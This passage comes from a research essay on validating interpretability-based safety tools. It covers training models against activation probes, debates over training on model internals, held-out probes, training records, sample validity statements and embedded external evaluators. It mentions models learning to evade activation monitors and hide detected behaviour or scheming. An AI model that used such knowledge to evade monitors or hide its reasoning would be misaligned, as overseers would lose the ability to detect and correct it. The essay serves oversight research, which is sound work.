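To measure monitorability, the researchers fitted new linear probes at every layer of the finished models and reported the best layer's AUC on 250 positive and 250 negative examples. For harmfulness, the original models scored 0.88 and 0.89. Models trained against a single probe scored 0.87 to 0.90 under all three treatments, and those trained against a group of probes scored 0.84 to 0.87. For dishonesty, the AUC stayed at 0.98 to 0.99. Refitting therefore didn't stop new probes from detecting either property, although retraining made harmfulness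 harder to detect in some later layers, which the best layer's AUC doesn't show.

The AUC was just as high after training with frozen probes, when the models still gave harmful answers. If a new probe works, the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, but it may or may not give harmful answers. The text in the main test came from existing datasets, so the result doesn't show that the probe would catch harmful answers written by the trained model. On MASK, the AUC for dishonesty was only 0.73 before training and 0.69 to 0.72 afterwards, so good detection on the dataset used to fit the probes didn't carry over to MASK, where honesty had improved.

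These tests also don't show whether the original probe would still work. The updated probes rotated by up to 90 degrees during training, but probes for the same property can point in different directions anyway. Before any training against probes, Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes on different samples of the same data. The average cosine similarity between these probes was only 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees.

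In other experiments, models have learned to escape activation monitors. Nobody has tested whether refitting would still help in much longer training, in larger models or against attackers who know about the probes. Refitting also needs labelled examples, which developers may not have for a behaviour such as hidden scheming.

### The dispute over training on internals

Zvi (2025) argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train on a model's outputs and use the tools that examine how it produced them only for auditing, because penalising what a tool detects teaches the model to hide it. In *(highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes agrees about straightforward training of language models but defends research on a different design, in which the reward can't directly change the part of the system that the tool reads. Even there, the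 reward could reinforce a deceptive plan that happened to avoid detection.

Nanda, in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for what developers want, so there is no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid training on internals. Activations might show, for example, whether a model behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. Nanda considers the loss of an independent test the strongest objection, but doubts that current tools are reliable enough to assume they can serve as one.

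Nanda also expected regularly retraining the probe to be riskier than keeping it frozen, because retraining could produce models that probes can't easily read. The later experiments confirmed that a new probe can work on a model trained against a frozen one. They showed little of the damage Nanda feared from retraining, at least in short runs.

Some researchers already use internals to shape training. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, planted unwanted habits, such as overconfidence, in 5% of a model's training data. One of their remedies subtracts a score for the habit, which can come from a probe, a steering vector or an SAE feature, from the reward:

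new reward = original reward − λ × score for the unwanted habit

This and most of their other remedies substantially reduced the habits in the model's answers. They also used SAE features to inspect preference data before training. This lets developers correct the data without penalising the activations that an auditor will later read.

Other proposals take intermediate positions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) proposes using some measures of good behaviour in training and reserving others for evaluation. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* would allow training against interpretability tools once, with no capabilities training afterwards, so that repeated rounds can't select for misbehaviour that the tools miss. The Llama result is another reason to put such training last, since even harmless fine-tuning can undo the benefits of such training. Reserving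 some measures for evaluation helps an auditor more, because it leaves evidence that training hasn't directly optimised.

### Held-out probes and the training record

A held-out probe is stronger evidence than the probe used in training, because training did not directly reward lowering its score. Suppose the two probes have directions of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.25, and both give toxic responses a score of 2. If training moves the activations by 3 against the first probe's direction, that probe's score falls to −1. The held-out probe's score falls by only 0.75, to 1.25, so with a threshold of 0 it still flags the responses.

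An auditor should therefore be suspicious if the training probe's scores fall much further than the held-out probe's. This check has to use the scores, not the AUC. A held-out probe can share the training probe's weaknesses if both learned from similar data. It also stops being independent if developers keep adjusting the training until the held-out probe's scores look good. Anthropic similarly warns about repeatedly adjusting training against the same evaluations.

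The auditor can't make this comparison without knowing which tools the developer trained against. A useful record would list each tool, the stage at which it affected training, whether gradients passed through it and whether the developer refitted it. It should also include indirect uses, such as choosing training data with a probe.

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for its model Claude Mythos Preview contains part of such a record. Anthropic states that it didn't train against monitors that read activations or the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), with two exceptions. Filters with access to the chain of thought had screened some fine-tuning data from earlier models. A technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic reserves its main monitoring and audits as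 a "test set" and develops fixes for the problems they find using separate tests.

Neither exception involved a probe, but the error shows that what happens in training can differ from a developer's policy. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) suggests that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the error. At its rate of 8%, a sample of that size would include an affected input over 99.9% of the time. The paper also describes an earlier error that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for another model, Claude Opus 4.6. The same check would have had less than a 1% chance of including an input affected by that error.

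To catch errors that sampling could miss, Redwood Research suggests an automated check that changes only the chain of thought and tests whether the reward changes. Developers could similarly change only a probe's score to test whether the score had accidentally entered the reward.

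## Should a safety tool state the training conditions under which it is valid?

Developers of a safety tool should state the training conditions under which they have shown it works, mainly so that users know when to test it again. The stated conditions can't replace testing, because a model's training history is only a rough guide to whether a tool will fail. They matter more when nobody can test the tool directly, as in a search for a hidden behaviour with no labelled examples.

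The developers would name the checkpoints on which they tested the tool, the training changes after which it still worked, and the events that would invalidate the test result. The tool may still work after such an event, but they would need to retest it before relying on it, just as a careful laboratory recalibrates a balance after somebody moves it.

### A sample statement

The statement below is for a probe that flags harmful requests to a chat model. The probe, model and figures are invented, but the fields are based on failures researchers have measured.

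| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe flags prompts that ask for help with causing harm. It doesn't predict whether the model will refuse them. |
| Checkpoint | Chat model release 3.1 at 16 bits, identified by a hash of its weight files. The probe reads layer 18, averaged over the prompt's tokens, with the usual chat markers. |
| Threshold | 2.4. At this score the probe flags 1% of 10,000 ordinary harmless prompts, 6% of 1,000 harmless prompts with alarming words, and 78% of 500 harmful prompts. |
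| Permitted updates | 8-bit quantization of the weights, tested on this checkpoint. Repeat the count on ordinary prompts afterwards. |
| Voiding events | Any fine-tuning, including LoRA; reinforcement learning; distillation; pruning; 4-bit quantization; a new input format. |
| Tools used in training | The developer didn't train against this probe or select data with it. A text classifier screened the fine-tuning data. No test prompt appeared in the training data. |
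| Revalidation test | Run the 10,000 ordinary prompts and the 500 harmful ones. The probe passes if it flags 70 to 140 of the ordinary prompts and at least 360 of the harmful ones. |

The hash is a short code computed from the files, and in practice it changes if even one weight does. It lets a user confirm that the deployed model is the one the developers tested.

The pass marks allow for chance variation. If nothing has changed, the probe should flag about 100 ordinary prompts, give or take 20. If the false-positive rate has doubled or halved, the count will be near 200 or 50 and will rarely fall between 70 and 140. A probe whose detection rate for harmful prompts has dropped from 78% to 68% would fail the second part of the test about 97% of the time.

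The sample permits 8-bit quantization because frozen probes lost little AUC under it in Duan's benchmark. The threshold may still need to change even if AUC holds steady, so the deployer repeats the count after a permitted update, except for the part that needs labelled harmful prompts.

Other tools need different fields. For a steering vector, the developers would give a strength instead of the threshold, along with a limit on side effects. Attribution patching needs no list of permitted updates, since the auditor runs it afresh on each model. However, comparing its estimates with exact patching on one checkpoint shows their accuracy only for that checkpoint.

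### What existing proposals would add

Researchers have called for parts of such a statement in several papers from 2026. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to specify three things about a claim. The estimand is the exact quantity a tool is meant to measure. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model that would be used to measure it. The equivalence class is the set of all explanations that fit the evidence equally well.

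Their main example is refusal. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model refuses, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable there. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that the intervention works under the tested conditions. Neither result establishes that the layer is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the intervention would work on new jailbreaks. Showing which change would have made the model refuse a particular prompt takes even stronger evidence, and the answer may not apply to other prompts.

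In the sample statement, one estimand is the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags on release 3.1 at a threshold of 2.4. If the developers leave out the checkpoint or the threshold, readers can't tell which quantity the 78% refers to. Joshi and colleagues also ask researchers to state when a conclusion will transfer to new conditions, and a new checkpoint is a new condition.

Two models can be equivalent under one set of tests and differ under another, which is a reason to describe the test prompts too. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Similarly, SAEs revealed most of the planted submarine models only when Szablewski and colleagues used military prompts. An auditor who had tried only general prompts could not have told those models from clean ones.

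Sarpong and Commey concentrate on the method in their ten-item checklist for feature attribution techniques such as saliency maps and integrated gradients. Among other things, researchers would report the model and its training data, the baseline, the path, the random seeds and the failure modes likely to apply. They would also run at least one test with randomised weights or scrambled training labels, and give at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability.

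Sarpong and Commey accept that an attribution depends on its baseline, and object only if the researcher hides the choice of baseline or presents the result as the single correct answer. The same standard suits a tool that depends on a model's training. But their checklist leaves out circuits and SAEs, and its item on the model doesn't mention the checkpoint or later updates.

The strictest proposal comes from Guide Labs, a developer of models designed to be interpretable. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call an attribution faithful only if it meets two conditions. Under the first, agreement, the effect that the attribution predicts for an intervention has to match the effect that somebody observes:

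|observed change in output − predicted change| ≤ ξ

Here ξ is a tolerance chosen in advance. The other condition, validity, requires the developer to have trained the model on the altered states the intervention creates, or regularized it for them.

On the saturated curve from earlier, 1 − exp(−5*x*), plain saliency predicts only about a thirtieth of the real effect, so it fails on agreement for any reasonable tolerance. Integrated gradients predicts the full effect and passes. It can still fail on validity if the baseline is a kind of input absent from training, such as text whose word vectors are all zero, because the model's output there may show only how it extrapolates.

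Madsen and colleagues built a model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy both conditions. Its training repeatedly hides tokens behind a mask marker and has the model fill them in, so a missing word is a familiar input. The model also computes the score for each possible next token as a sum:

logit = contributions of labelled concepts + unexplained remainder

If an auditor removes one concept's contribution at this last step, the logit changes by exactly that amount. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much training compute.

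This definition makes a tool's validity depend on the model's training history, and most of the tools discussed so far would not meet it on ordinary models. Activation patching, for example, puts an activation from one prompt into the processing of another, a combination that normal training doesn't produce. The definition is also stricter than necessary for a probe used as an alarm, and makes most sense for tools meant to explain why a model gave an answer.

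Such a model still needs later checks. Madsen and colleagues expect weaker guarantees when a developer adds their constraints only in fine-tuning. A customer who fine-tuned Steerling-8B without the constraints would have to test whether the concept labels were still accurate.

Biderman and colleagues argue that researchers can't understand a mechanism from the finished model alone. They describe neurons that respond to only one class of image, which once looked like a promising way to interpret classifiers. Later work found that these neurons hurt performance, and further work found that they were left over from early training. Someone who examined only the final checkpoint could have mistaken these leftovers for an important part of the computation.

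Tigges and colleagues found that high-level mechanisms stay consistent across checkpoints, but the particular neurons involved change considerably. A validity statement for a circuit could therefore make a broader claim about the general mechanism than about the list of neurons, which holds only for the checkpoints where somebody has checked it.

### Why not simply test the tool?

An auditor who has the target model and enough labelled examples can test a tool directly. For the probe in the sample statement, that test provides most of the information the auditor needs. If the probe does equally well on two models with different training histories, the auditor has little reason to trust it less on one of them.

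Direct testing is harder when nobody can label the cases. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* makes this argument about probes for deception, which are appealing because a researcher can fit a linear classifier on a few examples without understanding how the model works, and it often generalises surprisingly well. But it is hard to show that the probe detects deception, so the effort a researcher saves by using it without mechanistic work is needed later to validate it.

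Suppose a probe flags 50 of 10,000 answers. If it looks for bomb recipes, a person can count the false alarms by reading those 50 answers. Reading them may not help if the probe looks for deception, because a false answer could be an honest mistake and a misleading one could consist entirely of true statements. According to the essay, probes are highly reasonable for detecting jailbreaks, where people can judge the text, but validating a probe for internal deception will probably take advances in mechanistic interpretability or in behavioural tests.

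Researchers can test a safety tool on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known behaviour. How well the tool finds that behaviour depends on the training method, and the methods don't rank consistently from easier to harder to detect. An auditor who relies on such a test therefore has to know how the researchers trained the organisms and how the developer trained the target model. If the organisms learned from demonstrations but the suspected behaviour would have come from reinforcement learning, the tool is untested for that case. It may still work, but a clean result is weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

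Even with good labels, the auditor may need facts that the test can't supply. The test prompts may have been in the training data, so the probe could do better on them than on new ones. The developer may have trained the model against the probe, in which case the auditor also needs a held-out probe. The auditor also needs to know whether the model has been updated, since a test on last month's checkpoint is no evidence about this month's.

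Biderman and colleagues answer a more general version of the objection, that AI needs no deeper theory because experiments, benchmarks and later fixes are enough. They accept that this approach has produced real progress, but point out that success at one scale gives limited guidance at the next. In practice, oversight tools therefore need a new test on each new checkpoint, because nobody can predict the result with confidence.

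### Can history predict which tools will fail?

Validity conditions based on training history are useful only if that history helps predict which tools fail, and the evidence for this is mixed. Duan's best predictor reached a correlation of only about 0.7 with the actual changes in AUC, and the same kind of fine-tuning did far more damage in some studies than in others. Broad categories can also mislead. Two 4-bit quantization methods changed the same planted preference in opposite directions, and different kinds of adversarial training had different effects on saliency maps. A validity statement should therefore name the exact method, such as NF4, and not only "4-bit quantization".

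Some critics argue that neural networks are too complex, or their training too random, for any useful theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that scaling laws already predict a model's loss before training ends, and that scientists successfully use statistics to study other random processes. By their standard, a mature science would let a developer forecast a model's properties from its training setup. Those properties could include which oversight tools will work on the model, though current methods can't yet predict this.

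A validity condition can be useful with much weaker predictions, because it is only used to decide when to repeat a test. In Duan's benchmark, about 752 of the 768 big drops in AUC followed fine-tuning, so the rule "test again after fine-tuning, but not after quantization" would have caught 98% of them while requiring tests of only two thirds of the cells. More than half of those tests would have found no big drop. But for the sample probe, an unnecessary test requires running 10,500 stored prompts, while a missed failure could cause thousands of false alarms a day or leave harmful requests undetected.

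The 98% figure is probably too high for other settings. It comes from two models and a limited set of updates, and it covers only failures that show up in the AUC.

How much an auditor needs the training record depends on the tool and its purpose.

| Use of the tool | What a test on the current model can settle | What the training record adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe for a concept with labels | Whether the ranking and threshold still hold | When to repeat the test |
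| Attribution patching | How far estimates differ from exact patching on a sample of components | Little, on present evidence |
| SAE from an earlier checkpoint | How well it reconstructs activations, and whether a sample of labels still fits | When to recheck the labels |
| Probe that affected training | Whether a held-out probe agrees on new examples | That the auditor needs a held-out probe at all |
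| Search for an unknown behaviour | Whether the tool finds behaviours that researchers planted | How closely the planted cases resemble the target's training, and which earlier checkpoint to compare |

The training record matters most in the last two rows. In the first three, an auditor who knows nothing about a model's training history can compensate by testing the tool on every checkpoint they receive.

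### What outside auditors can learn about training

Developers may refuse to disclose how they trained a model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding safety-relevant information from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to show the information to outside evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

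In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team can publish its conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

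METR's earlier *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives some idea of what such access can produce. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was also allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. The review concerned AI's contribution to AI research, so it doesn't show whether METR could obtain the records needed to validate a probe.

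OpenAI announced its own arrangements in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with terms that are more specific about training. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will receive selected training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of training interventions. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to relevant checkpoints and to records of the model's attempts. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

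With this access, Apollo Research could probably fill in much of the sample statement for the checkpoints it receives. In particular, the records of training interventions might show whether a probe influenced the reward or the choice of data. But OpenAI selects the checkpoints and decides which data are relevant, so the absence of a recorded intervention wouldn't prove that none took place.

The publication rules could also leave a field blank, because Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an employee mentions that a harmfulness probe screened some fine-tuning data, but no document confirms it and OpenAI declines to attest to it. Apollo Research could then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but could not report the screening. OpenAI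 may also request redactions of confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is understaffed, that it has close social ties to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. These objections also apply to checking training records. An evaluator who has confirmed one checkpoint's history may be unable to confirm the next one's if the developer can end the arrangement.

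An evaluator with access during training could run a tool at successive checkpoints and see when its readings change, which records alone can't show. This may be impossible afterwards, because the developer may not have kept the checkpoints. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. It argues that such tests could not have caught incidents that arose earlier in development.

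Most users of a model will never have this kind of access, but a developer could give them some useful facts without revealing much about how it trains. It could publish a hash for each release, confirm that it hasn't fine-tuned the model since a tested checkpoint, and list the oversight tools that affected training. Embedded evaluators could check these statements against internal records. If a developer won't provide this information, the user should write "unknown" in the field and treat the tool as invalid until it passes a new test.

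### Standards and empty forms

Formal standards for this kind of reporting are at an early stage. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) stated that there were no standards yet for what information embedded evaluators should have or how they should report their findings. That statement is about evaluators, so it doesn't rule out a requirement for individual tools in some law, technical standard or company safety framework. Sarpong and Commey describe their checklist as a proposal, not a standard the research community has ratified.

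A requirement to state training conditions could also become a formality. Sarpong and Commey illustrate their checklist with an imaginary study of integrated gradients. Under the model and its training, they list only a ResNet-50 classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. That description fits many sets of weights, including adversarially trained ones, whose saliency maps can look quite different. A researcher could therefore complete the item in good faith and still omit whether the model was adversarially trained, the fact that matters most for the map.

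Entries are more useful when they are specific enough to be proved wrong. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around developers' safety claims, which evaluators try to verify or falsify. An evaluator with the weights and prompts could check "Flags between 0.7% and 1.4% of these 10,000 prompts on release 3.1" in one run, whereas "Validated on a range of recent models" gives them almost nothing to check.

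Developers could test whether the stated conditions are correct by publishing the result of every revalidation along with the update that prompted it. They can add a kind of update to the permitted list if probes almost always pass revalidation after it, and should remove a permitted kind if probes often fail after it.
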